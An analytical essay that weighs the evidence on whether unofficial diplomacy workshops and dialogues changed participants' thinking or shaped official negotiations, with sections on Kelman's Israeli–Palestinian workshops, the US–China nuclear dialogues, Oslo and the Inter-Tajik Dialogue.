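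Rouhana proposes an experiment to test whether learning about the other side's needs makes people's thinking more complex. Third parties would lead each group through one of four activities in two 90-minute sessions: presenting each side's political needs, sensitivity training, discussing forgiveness, or negotiation training. Researchers would compare the groups on complexity, stereotypes, acceptance of the other side's needs, willingness to reconcile, and ability to reach an agreement that benefits both sides. He expects examining needs to raise complexity more than sensitivity training would.

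The experiment would show whether a facilitator's actions matter, but not whether having a facilitator matters, because every group would have one.

Transcripts allow an easier but weaker test. A researcher can score what participants say shortly before and after each intervention, as Hale and Gratch did with their online sellers. Real workshops rarely have unmediated sessions to show how often discussions improve without intervention, but a facilitator might agree to let a coin toss decide whether she speaks or stays silent each time she would normally intervene.

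### From changed speech to changed belief

Even an excellent record shows only what people said under unusual rules. If Kelman's participants make fewer accusations by the third day, they may simply have learned to follow the rule against making them.

Participants may also speak strategically. Rouhana notes that they can use a workshop, in coordination with policymakers at home, to find out whether the other side would accept an idea, and that some may exploit it to gain an advantage in negotiations. If a former ambassador muses about sharing a holy site, the transcript can't show whether he has changed his mind or his foreign minister asked him to see how the others would react.

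An audience can change how people reason even when they make no such calculation. In an experiment published in 1983, Tetlock told some people that they would have to justify their opinions to a stranger. When they didn't know the stranger's views, they thought about the issues in a more complex way. When they knew that the stranger was a liberal or a conservative, they tended to shift their opinions toward the stranger's instead. Workshop participants have to justify themselves to adversaries, colleagues and facilitators all at once, so they are very likely to become more careful. The extra complexity may be genuine and still disappear when they are back among people who agree with them.

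Experts can also hide a change in their thinking, especially when a superior is in the room, so the best available check is to compare what they say in different places. Rouhana suggests studying participants' articles and speeches to see whether they use what they learned when new events occur. A researcher could collect a columnist's articles from the year before and the year after a workshop, remove the dates, and have coders score how each article explains the other side's actions. Articles by a similar columnist who did not attend would show how much such explanations had changed over the same period without a workshop. Participants writing for their own public may tone down what they have learned to stay credible, so finding a change in their articles is much stronger evidence than finding none. A confidential interview that asks a participant to explain last week's news as his adversary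 would see it could help find changes that people keep to themselves.

A change in what participants say can also be useful when they don't believe what they are saying. Even if the former ambassador was only testing an idea, the Palestinians have learned that an Israeli of his rank can discuss it in front of his colleagues. They may report this to their own leaders, who may then ask for something they had thought impossible. This would be a change in the listeners' thinking, which a questionnaire about the ambassador's own views would not detect.

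## Retrospective reviews of the US–China nuclear dialogues

American and Chinese nuclear experts met between 2004 and 2019, in private like the participants in Kelman's workshops. Those workshops left no minutes, but the American organisers of the nuclear dialogues wrote reports on the meetings, and participants from both countries later published reviews of the whole series. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii.

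The two governments hardly discussed nuclear weapons officially during those years. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed in 2006 to start an official dialogue, but only one seminar followed, at the Pentagon in 2008, before a dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan halted the effort. The two sides therefore had to explain their positions mostly in unofficial meetings, where participants discussed what would make the nuclear relationship stable, whether American missile defences threatened China's ability to retaliate, and how a war over Taiwan might escalate.

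### Co-hosts and no outsider

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, spent about $5 million on the dialogue over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Several American think tanks organised the Beijing meetings, and for many years the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, played the main role. The Naval Postgraduate School convened the meetings in Hawaii. The main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International Strategic Studies, a think tank with ties to the military.

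The first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, had 29 participants, who presented formal papers and answered questions. From 2009, the Beijing meetings grew to more than 80 people. The Chinese participants included diplomats, weapons scientists and officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles. The Americans included serving officials and retired four-star commanders. Everyone attended in a private capacity and spoke off the record. The Hawaii meetings were less formal and had a larger share of academics.

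Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, explains that the organisers wanted a retired four-star officer to lead the American delegation in Beijing and someone less senior to lead it in Hawaii. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, refers to the dialogue's co-chairs. Neither Wheeler nor Roberts's volume mentions a facilitator from outside the two countries. Like Dartmouth, the meetings provide only indirect evidence about third-party facilitation, because one side's defence department paid for them and co-hosts ran them.

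Other unofficial dialogues ran in the same years. A committee of the US National Academies had been meeting Chinese scientists since 1988, and between 2006 and 2008 the two groups wrote a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese. The State Department sponsored a separate arms control conference until 2016. Some people attended more than one series, including Hu Side, the weapons scientist who headed the Chinese group. If he understood American policy better by 2015, it would be hard to tell which meetings had caused the change.

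### Reviewers with a stake

Wheeler worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, one of the think tanks that first organised the Beijing series. He wrote his review for an assessment of China's nuclear programme that Congress had ordered, so he mainly asked what Americans could learn about Chinese forces and plans. He relied on reports of the meetings, correspondence with participants and published Chinese writings. After 15 rounds of talks, he judged their contribution to American understanding "modest and slow". He still recommended continuing them, partly because they corrected misperceptions and trained younger experts.

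Brad Roberts attended most of the meetings, briefly helped organise them, and was responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013. For his review, he drew on the organisers' reports and, to a lesser extent, his own notes. His volume also has chapters by Lewis Dunn, a retired American ambassador, and two Chinese participants: Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, and Li Bin, a physicist who had worked at a Chinese nuclear weapons institute. Roberts considers the dialogue a success that exceeded expectations, but he lists disappointments, including the failure to agree on what the main risks were or how to reduce them.

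*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) relies mainly on the same kind of reports. Santoro had helped to organise the dialogue and had written or co-written several of those reports, and Gromoll had attended many rounds while working at the State Department. The agency that funded the dialogue also funded their review, which describes the dialogue as "win-win". Santoro's later review, funded by a private foundation, is more reserved. He still thinks both sides benefited, but says nobody can tell whether the meetings brought official talks any closer.

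All these American reviewers had reasons to see the dialogue as worthwhile, so Rouhana's warning that organisers overestimate their own success applies to them. They also shared sources, which makes their agreement that the dialogue was useful much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent researchers would be. They are reliable on who attended and what people presented, and more believable when they admit disappointments. They are least reliable on what other people came to believe, because they worked from meeting reports and memories rather than measurements of participants' views before and after.

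Their accounts of the same meetings differ accordingly. Roberts writes that in the dialogue's last years the Chinese were repeating the same arguments about arms control they had made since the 1990s. Santoro and Gromoll describe a shift from complete disinterest to real curiosity. They recall Chinese participants saying in 2016 that their military had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations. The accounts could both be accurate if China's conditions stayed the same while its experts became more interested in the details. But without a transcript, a reader can't tell whether Roberts missed a change or Santoro and Gromoll exaggerated one.

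The Chinese accounts also differ. Yao lists space, cyber and other emerging technologies among the subjects discussed, while Li says that technologies other than missile defence received little or no attention.

### What Americans learned about China

Wheeler gives a clear example of American learning. The SM-3 is an American interceptor missile that can be launched from warships. Chinese participants explained in several presentations that advanced versions might stop many of the missiles China would fire in retaliation for a nuclear attack, if the ships were near the American coast. The United States did not expect to station ships there routinely, and Wheeler says most Americans had not appreciated the concern. This is better evidence than a general claim of greater understanding, because he identifies what the Americans had missed and how they learned it.

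The Americans also learned why their assurances about missile defence did not reassure China. US officials often said that the system could not stop a large-scale attack by Russia or China. But China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it planned to retaliate with whatever survived an American strike. If ten missiles survived, a defence able to stop ten would be a serious threat to China, even if it would be useless against several hundred. According to Roberts, Chinese analysts believed that American officials had failed to understand this.

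Some of what the Americans learned was about disagreements within China. In 2008 they heard that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep, abandon or qualify the no-first-use promise, and had decided to improve the quality of their forces rather than greatly increase their number. However, Wheeler warns that it may be impossible to know how closely disagreements at the meetings matched those inside the government. Chinese participants also told the Americans that they held coordination sessions before coming.

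The information the Americans received in 2008 also became less reliable over time. By 2020 Roberts was asking whether the preference for quality over quantity still guided Chinese planning. Two years later Santoro described new evidence of a rapid build-up, including reports of more than 100 new missile silos. This doesn't prove that the Chinese participants had misled anyone. Their leaders may have changed the policy later, and the participants had often warned that China might need a larger force if American defences improved. Americans who remembered that warning would have been less surprised by the build-up than those who remembered only the preference for quality. But even an expert who remembers everything he learned about an adversary can be wrong if the adversary later changes its policy.

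Each side could also misjudge what the other had learned. Yao believes that after several rounds the Americans stopped challenging the authenticity of China's no-first-use promise, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll say that the Americans gave the promise little weight because nobody could verify it. People may stop arguing about a claim because they have accepted it or because they are tired of arguing, and the other side can't easily tell which.

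### What changed in Chinese thinking

Yao's chapter is the best evidence of Chinese learning because she describes it as a participant. She writes that the Chinese learned enough American terminology, and the Americans enough about Chinese thinking, to communicate in a new and better way. This took years of work on basic words. For example, the Chinese term for "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so the Chinese were alarmed when Americans talked of strengthening deterrence.

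The United States refuses to promise that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese experts had often taken this to mean that it planned to do so. Yao also reports learning that the refusal does not necessarily imply such a policy, which she now counts as common ground. Wheeler had noticed that the Chinese raised the issue less often in later meetings, and Santoro and Gromoll say that most of the Chinese delegation, though not all, accepted the American explanation. This is the best-supported change in the reviews because Yao, a Chinese participant, confirms what the Americans thought they saw. The change was a better understanding of American policy, not approval of it, and the Chinese kept asking for the promise.

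Her claim of consensus is less convincing on "mutual vulnerability", the condition in which each country could retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons. Yao lists this as something both countries have to accept to some degree. Senior Americans told the Chinese that such vulnerability was already a fact, but that no president could say so publicly without alarming Congress and American allies. The experts may have largely agreed about the facts, but Roberts notes that the US government never gave China an answer.

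The most worrying misunderstanding in Santoro and Gromoll's review was about satellites. Chinese participants reasoned that the American military relied so heavily on satellites that it would have to back down if China destroyed them early in a conflict. The Americans objected strongly that such an attack would sharply escalate the conflict and could even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese "seemed incredulous", and both sides then began to look more seriously at the connections between space and nuclear conflict.

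This shows that the Chinese heard an important objection, but not that they believed it. The Americans had an obvious reason to make their response sound as dangerous as possible, since the threat might deter an attack. A Chinese officer might reasonably have gone home less sure of his theory without abandoning it. Even that doubt could matter in a crisis, but nobody reports asking the Chinese participants afterwards whether they had any.

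Years of explanation did little to reduce Chinese distrust of US missile defence. One Chinese military participant told the Americans, "We are not idiots." When the United States deployed the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, it said the system was meant to stop North Korean missiles. China declined an official technical briefing, but Chinese experts heard one at the dialogue and asked detailed questions. In 2017 the two sides still disagreed deeply about whether such systems endangered China's ability to retaliate.

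The Chinese may have understood the assurances but doubted that they would last, so this was not necessarily a misperception that the dialogue failed to correct. The Americans themselves said that their regional defences would protect allies from missiles from any country. Congress later removed the word "limited" from the law on national missile defence, and in 2019 President Trump promised to destroy any missile launched at the United States from anywhere.

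Participants also spent a lot of time on official positions. Wheeler writes that the American organisers called the complaints the Chinese repeated from their government "boilerplate", though these took up less time in later rounds. According to Santoro and Gromoll, each side eventually stated its position on Taiwan and moved on. Roberts admits that the Americans recited familiar positions too. We can infer little about anyone's private views from this repetition, because officials from the participants' own countries were in the room.

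Li's Chinese assessment is less favorable than Yao's. He thinks the dialogues helped the two expert communities understand each other and reach some agreements, but he describes growing suspicion on both sides and says Chinese experts could not tell why American arms control policy had changed. Both he and Yao wanted the meetings to resume, and both were subject to political pressure. Wheeler suspected that China had chosen Yao to present its nuclear policy to Americans. Li's and Yao's chapters help check the American reviewers' claims about what the Chinese learned, but they do not show what other Chinese participants privately thought.

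### Why the Americans suspended the dialogue

In 2018 the Chinese side postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on a department of the Chinese military and its head. The Hawaii meeting went ahead in 2019, but nobody came from China's missile force. The American side then suspended the dialogue and gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting, but it did not. This is probably why Roberts dates the end of the dialogue to 2019 and Yao to 2020.

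Roberts attributes the decision mainly to three things: the meetings were producing fewer new insights, China still refused to hold official talks, and American officials thought they had to carry out their threat to stop the unofficial ones. Fewer senior Chinese officers were attending, and the funding agency wanted to spend its money on dialogues with allies. Yao adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting American visas, and that officials at US airports had harassed several of them. At a workshop Roberts held in September 2020 with a dozen experts from each country, the Chinese experts blamed the decline mostly on the Trump administration's combative approach.

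Fifteen years of meetings may have changed some participants' minds even though no official talks followed, since Chinese leaders apparently did not take their experts' advice in this case. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks. Roberts writes that the Communist Party rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its experts, and one expert told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". If these accounts are right, the problem was that the experts could not persuade their leaders, not what happened at the meetings.

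The experts' support for official talks doesn't prove that the dialogue persuaded them, either. Arms control specialists may favour such talks anyway, or say they do to please their American hosts. Roberts also thinks some of the experts mainly wanted another place to criticise American policy.

Whether the lack of official talks counts as a failure also depends on the dialogue's purpose. Santoro and Gromoll call official talks the main American objective, and by that standard the dialogue failed. It may even have made official talks less likely, because Chinese participants began to argue that they were unnecessary when the unofficial ones were going so well. But Roberts says that the dialogue began without clearly defined objectives and the organisers mostly wanted to find out what was possible. The result would be easier to judge if they had set a goal and a deadline in 2004.

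There was at least one plausible effect on official diplomacy. Chinese participants told Americans several times that work on the glossary, and discussions of terminology at the Beijing and Hawaii meetings, had made China willing to lead a similar project among the five officially recognised nuclear powers. A shared glossary is a modest achievement, and the evidence is again self-reported. But the reports describe a specific official decision, so Chinese records or officials could confirm or contradict them.

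### Understanding an adversary without agreeing

Understanding an adversary can be worthwhile even if the United States and China never agree about Taiwan, missile defence or anything else. Suppose Chinese planners expect the United States to back down if they destroy its satellites, when it would actually escalate. A conversation that makes them doubt their plan could help prevent a war, which would be worth far more than $5 million.

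Such a lesson matters only if it reaches decision-makers, and there is some evidence that participants passed on what they learned. Chinese experts at the 2020 workshop stressed how useful it was for their leaders to have people who could explain American policy. Yao thinks the dialogue improved the advice both governments received, and Roberts says it helped new American officials learn the subject quickly. But nobody identifies a dangerous plan that either government dropped because of what it learned from the dialogue.

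Roberts says that American policy did not adapt to what participants had learned. US officials went on giving China much the same assurances about missile defence after hearing why these did not reassure it. But the United States may have understood that its missile defences increased China's fears and still decided that stopping North Korean missiles mattered more.

Better understanding can also make a situation more dangerous. The Americans told the Chinese they were worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places. In a war, an American strike on the conventional missiles might accidentally destroy nuclear ones, and China might think a nuclear attack had begun. The Chinese replied that these concerns made them more confident in the arrangement. They now had accurate information about what the Americans feared, and because that fear might discourage an American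 attack, they had a reason to keep the missiles together.

Understanding therefore helps most when both sides want to avoid the same outcome and one has misjudged how to do so, as in the satellite example. It helps less, and sometimes does harm, when one side benefits from the other's fear.

It is also hard to say how much of this understanding required the dialogue. Santoro and Gromoll acknowledge that much of what the Americans explained was already published, though the Chinese could ask questions about it. China published far less, so the Americans probably depended more on the meetings. To help answer this, organisers could have compared officials who attended with similar officials who only read the reports. They could have asked both groups to predict how China would react to, say, a new missile defence system, and later checked who was right.

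### What a different chair might have done

Santoro complains that participants spent most of their time explaining their countries' positions and rarely tried to solve problems, except occasionally in tabletop exercises, in which they played out an imaginary crisis. He wants the co-chairs to control discussions more tightly and push people towards solutions. Dunn was similarly frustrated that participants kept returning to the same complaints rather than building on what they had agreed at the previous meeting. Either a skilled outside facilitator or a firmer co-chair might have helped with both problems.

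The format seems to have mattered. Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke more freely in small groups and exercises, especially when the scenario involved fictitious countries or other nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan. In an exercise about the collapse of North Korea, however, the people playing China's leaders, when asked what China would do, asked what the United States would recommend. They later confided in informal conversation that Beijing would have problems if the North Koreans found out it was discussing such a collapse with Americans.

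These observations can't show how much the chairing mattered, because other things varied too. The Hawaii meetings, where Wheeler thought discussion was more open, were less formal and had less senior participants. Roberts links the progress of the middle years partly to new research that Americans did between meetings, which takes money and analysts rather than a facilitator. A facilitator could probably have done little about visas, sanctions or the Chinese government's unwillingness to host the next meeting.

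## Tracing workshop ideas into peace negotiations

Chinese nuclear experts apparently advised their leaders to open official talks but could not persuade them. In other conflicts, governments have adopted ideas discussed earlier in workshops, and organisers have claimed some of the credit. To check such a claim, researchers have to find out whether ideas, attitudes or people passed from the workshop into official negotiations or policy, as when a participant joins a negotiating team. They call this transfer.

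Researchers who cannot find a comparison group often use process tracing, which means studying a single case closely and asking what evidence each possible explanation predicts.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose a workshop produces a paper proposing joint patrols along a disputed border, and a researcher wants to know whether the officials responsible for the border got the idea from the workshop. She initially thinks there is a 30% chance that they did. She then learns that joint patrols have become official policy. She thinks this was 90% likely if the officials got the idea from the workshop and 60% likely if they didn't, because people who manage borders often think of joint patrols themselves.

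In 100 such cases, the workshop would supply the idea in 30, and patrols would become policy in 27 of those. Patrols would also become policy in 42 of the other 70. The workshop would therefore be the source in 27 of the 69 cases where patrols became policy, or 39%. That is higher than the initial 30%, but the researcher should still think the officials probably got the idea elsewhere.

Now suppose she finds an internal government draft that cites the workshop paper. Officials rarely record their sources, so she puts the chance of finding such a draft at only 40% even if the workshop supplied the idea. She puts it at 5% if the workshop didn't, since an official might cite the paper to support something he already wanted to do. Taken alone, the draft raises her estimate from 30% to 77%. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under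 the other. The draft is eight times as likely if the workshop was the source, while the policy is only one and a half times as likely.

Missing evidence would also lower her estimate by different amounts. If the patrols had never become policy, it would have dropped from 30% to about 10%. If she had searched the files and found no draft, it would have dropped only to 21%. A policy that resembles a workshop's proposal therefore does much more to keep a claim plausible than to prove it. She also can't treat the policy and the draft as independent evidence, because officials who cite a proposal in a draft are already moving toward adopting it.

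An unusual idea is easier to trace. If the workshop had proposed patrols of exactly seven people led by a retired schoolteacher, officials would have been much less likely to think of it themselves. If the chance of that were 10% rather than 60%, seeing the policy would raise the estimate to 79%, even without a draft.

These probabilities are invented. In a real case, an organiser and a sceptic would disagree about them, but stating them would show where they disagree. If they disagree about the 60%, they can look for the same idea in newspaper articles, older government papers or other workshops. They would still have to ask whether the government would have reached the same policy later without the workshop, and whether the participants needed a facilitator to write the paper.

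### How ideas leave the room

To find this kind of evidence, researchers need to know how workshop ideas usually reach peace negotiations. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives between 1992 and 2004. They interviewed 19 practitioners and held two meetings, each with ten more practitioners.

Some practitioners tried to reach decision-makers directly. They chose influential participants, sent recommendations to officials, lobbied, brought in foreigners with leverage, or set up their group as a source of policy advice. Others tried to reach decision-makers through the public, using the media, peace campaigns and opinion polls.

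The balance between elites and ordinary citizens in these initiatives changed with the official negotiations. All ten initiatives from before the Oslo accords involved elites, such as academics and policymakers. So did 32 of the 44 from the years of negotiation that followed, but only 10 of the 25 from after the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000. The organisers of the Geneva Initiative, in which prominent Israelis and Palestinians worked out a peace plan, first tried to influence officials and later concentrated on winning public support. Turning to the public made sense once governments had stopped negotiating, but it makes the transfer of ideas harder to trace than through a dated memorandum to a minister, because public opinion responds to everything in the news.

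Most of the practitioners put a lot of effort into choosing participants but had only vague ideas about how those people would later influence policy. They also showed little interest in how officials made decisions. One wanted to invite only elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and another wanted journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton point out that nobody had tested these theories. Few practitioners coordinated their work with other projects, and some said that competition for donors' money discouraged it.

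This is fairly credible evidence of poor planning, because the practitioners were describing their own work and had no obvious reason to make it sound less organised than it was. Their workshops may still have had influence, since a participant who has lunch with the foreign minister every week may pass on what he learned without a plan. But if the organisers never predicted how ideas would reach the negotiations, a researcher won't know where to look for evidence that they did. More recent work gives planning more attention. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023) covers both successful and failed transfer during the wars in Yemen and Syria, and includes a framework for planning and assessing it.

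The practitioners' theories of the conflict may help explain why they planned so little. Thirty-five of the 39 saw psychological causes such as fear, prejudice and distrust as central to the conflict. Only eight mentioned the imbalance of power or the occupation, and most of those were Palestinians. Practitioners who think the main problem is how people see each other can reasonably feel that their work is done when participants leave with a better opinion of the enemy. If they thought the problem was who controls the land, they would also have to ask how changing a few people's opinions would alter that.

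### Water and Jerusalem

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) examined four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. Engineers can measure and divide water, while Jerusalem contains places that both peoples consider holy. Comparing such different subjects is useful because a pattern that appears in both is less likely to be peculiar to one.

All the initiatives relied mainly on influential participants and affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. The process includes how well negotiators are prepared and how well they understand the other side, while the outcome is what they agree, such as how much water each side may pump. For example, a negotiator who has already heard the other side's engineers explain which wells they cannot give up may waste less time on proposals they will reject, even if the final division of water is the same.

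Çuhadar found one case where an initiative did affect the outcome. Its organisers carried out their transfer strategy effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political leadership was willing to act. She also found that transfer worked badly when it was uneven between the two sides. For example, if the Israelis from a water workshop advise their negotiators but the Palestinians don't, a jointly written proposal may look like an Israeli one to the Palestinian delegation.

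The comparison is more informative than a success story because it includes initiatives that had little effect on the outcome. But with only one success, nobody can tell which of the three conditions was essential. If a researcher infers "political willingness" from leaders' adoption of an idea, willingness will accompany every success by definition. She would need evidence of it from before the decision, such as a speech or an instruction to negotiators.

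The results suggest that inviting influential people is not enough. Çuhadar and Dayton think the most effective routes were direct contact with official negotiators and mediators, and moving key participants into the official talks. One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit in 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas on the two delegations. This transfer is unusually easy to trace because identifiable recipients could confirm it. The summit still failed, which shows how little transfer can achieve alone.

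In *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, Carson (2012) studied two later initiatives, one on Jerusalem's Old City and one on an international force that might help secure a peace agreement. Both used participants with close ties to officials, which should have helped. But there were no official negotiations for the ideas to enter while the initiatives were running, so Carson found it difficult to judge how successful they had been.

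Ideas may also travel from official negotiations into workshops. A participant writing in the Institute for Palestine Studies' *The Middle East Peace Process* recalls that unofficial talks often ran alongside the official ones and examined formal proposals in detail. If he is right, a workshop paper might resemble a government's position because someone close to the government brought it to the workshop. A researcher would have to establish which document came first.

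Smaller technical disputes may offer better evidence. For years, the Palestinian Water Authority and the Israeli body that administers part of the West Bank disagreed over the route of a pipeline that would carry water to farmers in the Jordan Valley. According to the Arava Institute's *Al Bireh Pipeline*, an unofficial environmental forum spent four years mediating between them, and the Israeli authorities issued a building permit in July 2022. The institute supports the project, so its account of the forum's role needs confirmation. But an independent researcher could check much of it, because it identifies the two offices, their disagreement and the date of the permit. The forum also had a more direct role than Kelman gave his facilitators, because it mediated between official bodies.

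### Did Kelman's workshops help to produce Oslo?

The most famous claim of transfer concerns the Oslo accords. In September 1993 Israel and the PLO recognised each other and signed a declaration of principles, after secret talks sponsored by Norway. Those talks had begun as unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and people connected with the PLO. This shows that an unofficial channel can turn into a negotiation, but not that Kelman's workshops contributed to the accords. The people meeting in Norway were working out the text of an agreement, which Kelman's participants were not expected to do.

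Kelman (1995) argued in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough* that his workshops had prepared people to negotiate productively, provided information and ideas that negotiators used, and encouraged a political atmosphere in which the two sides were open to a new relationship. Rouhana replies that there is no clear empirical evidence for these claims.

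The claim about people is the easiest to check. A researcher could compare the workshops' participant lists with the names of the delegates and their advisers. Overlap would be only modest evidence, because Kelman chose participants for their influence. It would be more convincing if a negotiator who had never attended a workshop recalled that colleagues who had were better at anticipating Palestinian objections, and could say when this made a difference.

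The claim about ideas has the same problem as the joint patrols. At Kelman's workshop in the early 1980s, the Palestinians insisted that any solution had to accept the PLO as their representative, and in 1993 Israel did so. But the PLO had publicly demanded this for years, so Israeli leaders hardly needed a workshop to learn of it. They had also tried negotiating, from 1991, with Palestinians from the occupied territories who did not formally represent the PLO, and those talks made little progress. Israel's recognition of the PLO is about equally likely whether or not the workshops supplied the idea, so it is very weak evidence that they did.

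Of the contributions attributed to workshops, a changed atmosphere is the hardest to test. Rouhana argues for it in more detail. Europeans in particular had organised so many meetings between Israelis and Palestinians that people in the region spoke of a "dialogue industry". Many of the Israelis who attended came from the left and the Labor Party, which was in government in 1993. Rouhana thinks the large number of people who had met the other side may have made it easier for the government to negotiate with the PLO once it wanted to. He also thinks meetings between mainstream Israelis and PLO members, which Israeli law had prohibited, gradually made such contact seem legitimate.

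This is plausible, but Kelman's workshops would deserve only a small share of the credit, because they were a few among hundreds of meetings. Their confidentiality also limited how much they could accustom the public to anything. Rouhana says there is no evidence that the meetings themselves pushed the government to negotiate.

He thinks strategic changes played a major part. Israel faced a continuing confrontation with the Palestinians on the ground, the 1991 Gulf War had weakened the PLO, and the Soviet Union had collapsed, leaving the United States as the dominant power in the region. These changes explain the timing of Oslo much better than the workshops do, because they all came in the few years before it, whereas Kelman had been bringing Israelis and Palestinians together since the 1970s.

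Strategic pressure explains why leaders wanted a deal better than it explains how they reached one. A government can decide to talk to an enemy and still fail to reach a deal because its negotiators misread what the enemy can accept. Workshops could have helped negotiators avoid such misreadings even if they had no influence on the decision to talk. Kriesberg, in *Mediation and the Transformation of the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict*, similarly compares what unofficial facilitators and powerful mediators such as American presidents contributed at different stages. On present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that Kelman's workshops prepared some people to negotiate more effectively, but not that Oslo depended on the workshops.

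### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue's paper trail

Saunders's dialogue in Tajikistan left better evidence, because its participants wrote down their proposals. The country's civil war broke out in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Slim (2005), in *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan*, attributes the war to several causes, including that collapse, regional politics and the way Tajikistan was created. Members of different factions first met in Moscow in March 1993, and Americans and Russians took turns chairing their meetings. Unlike the Dartmouth Conference, which inspired it, the dialogue therefore had chairs from outside the conflict, although Russia had troops and interests of its own in Tajikistan.

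In March 1994, a month before official negotiations began, the participants wrote their first joint memorandum. They proposed that the negotiators divide their work among four groups, covering the return of refugees, political change, disarmament and economic recovery. According to Conciliation Resources' *Inter-Tajik dialogue*, they had produced 18 such memoranda by about the end of the decade. The participants accepted that the government and opposition leaders would do the negotiating, and wrote the memoranda to keep them informed of ideas from the Dialogue.

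In December 1996 the president and the opposition leader agreed to create a Commission on National Reconciliation. The official text (United Nations, 1996) tasked it with carrying out the agreements from the talks, creating trust and mutual forgiveness, and opening a broad dialogue among the country's political forces. The *Statute of the Commission on National Reconciliation* (PA-X) also gave it a part in bringing the opposition into the government. The Commission later worked through four subcommissions on political, military, refugee and legal questions.

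Three of the four subjects match the memorandum, which came first. But almost any country emerging from a civil war has to deal with refugees, armed men and the division of power, so officials could easily have arrived at the same list. The fourth subject was different, and the decision to create the Commission came nearly three years after the memorandum. The participants had also proposed groups to help negotiate, while the Commission's main job was to carry out agreements. The match therefore resembles the joint patrols more than the patrols led by a schoolteacher. It would be much stronger evidence if a researcher found that the people who drafted the Commission's statute had copied wording from a memorandum.

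Military and diplomatic pressure is a good alternative explanation for the timing of the December agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Foes Agree to Try Ending Tajikistan’s 4-Year Civil War* reported that guerrillas had recently captured a regional centre and had controlled the gateway to the mountainous east for much of the year. Opposition commanders had also appealed to their leader to settle, and Russian diplomats had hurried to broker a deal in time for President Boris Yeltsin's return to work after heart trouble. These pressures don't explain why the two sides chose a reconciliation commission, which the newspaper described as a step they had not tried in earlier talks. The Dialogue might have influenced that choice, but showing this would require documents or testimony from the negotiators.

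People moved from the Dialogue into the negotiations too. According to Conciliation Resources, one government delegate and two opposition delegates at the first official round had taken part in the Dialogue. The Sustained Dialogue Institute, which continues Saunders's work, says "many" participants joined the official negotiating team. Both could be true if more joined in later rounds, but the count is more useful. Tajikistan had a small political class, so some overlap was likely even if the Dialogue made no difference. The overlap was also slightly uneven between the two sides, and Çuhadar found that uneven transfer of people could be a barrier.

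Attendance also doesn't show that a delegate used anything he learned in the Dialogue. Minutes of the official talks would be better evidence if they showed, for instance, that the three delegates were the first to propose dividing the work into groups.

Much of this account probably comes from people who ran the Dialogue. Saunders's archive at George Mason University includes *Tajikistan Dialogue Documents, 2000-2001*, which contains a report by Saunders and Randa Slim with almost the same title as the Conciliation Resources article. Saunders and Slim had reason to notice evidence that the Dialogue had influence more readily than evidence that it didn't, though this doesn't make the dates or the count of delegates wrong.

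An independent researcher could go further with the same archive. *Tajik Dialogue* (1993) describes the first meeting and lists who attended, and the researcher could compare that list with the delegations at every official round. The memoranda, letters and meeting summaries in *Tajikistan Dialogue Documents, 1994* might show who received the proposals and whether anyone replied. With a later collection, *The Tajik Conflict 1992-1999, Memoranda 1-25*, the researcher could follow a proposal from one meeting to the next. But an organiser's files mostly show what the Dialogue sent out. To learn what negotiators read and used, the researcher would also need the papers of the UN mediators and the two Tajik sides.

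The Tajik evidence is still better than the evidence on Oslo. A dated proposal preceded the official talks, and some participants became negotiators soon afterwards. This supports the view that the Dialogue helped prepare some people and ideas for the negotiations, but the evidence that the Dialogue shaped the final settlement is much weaker.

### What more cases can add

A single case could be a fluke, so Ronald Fisher, a leading scholar of these workshops, compared nine long, violent conflicts in a 2005 book. The cases included meetings in England between Afrikaners and the African National Congress in the late 1980s, and contacts between Georgians and South Ossetians. For each effort, Fisher asked the same questions about how its results reached people who had not taken part. According to Çuhadar and Dayton, he concluded that such efforts often help peacemaking.

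The word "often" is a problem if researchers choose cases because the workshops seem to have succeeded. Fisher was open about this kind of selection in a 2006 article whose title refers to "successful cases". Studying only successes can't show whether a feature they share makes success likely. Suppose all nine workshops in a set of successes had influential participants, but so did 54 of 60 workshops that achieved nothing. Then only 9 of the 63 workshops with influential participants succeeded, or 14%, and an organiser who recruited such participants would still usually fail.

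Successful cases are still worth studying because they show that transfer can happen and provide examples of how. If the same route appears in South Africa and the Caucasus, it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one country. Researchers can then look for that route in cases that failed. If participants joined the official delegations just as often in those cases, their joining probably doesn't explain the successes.

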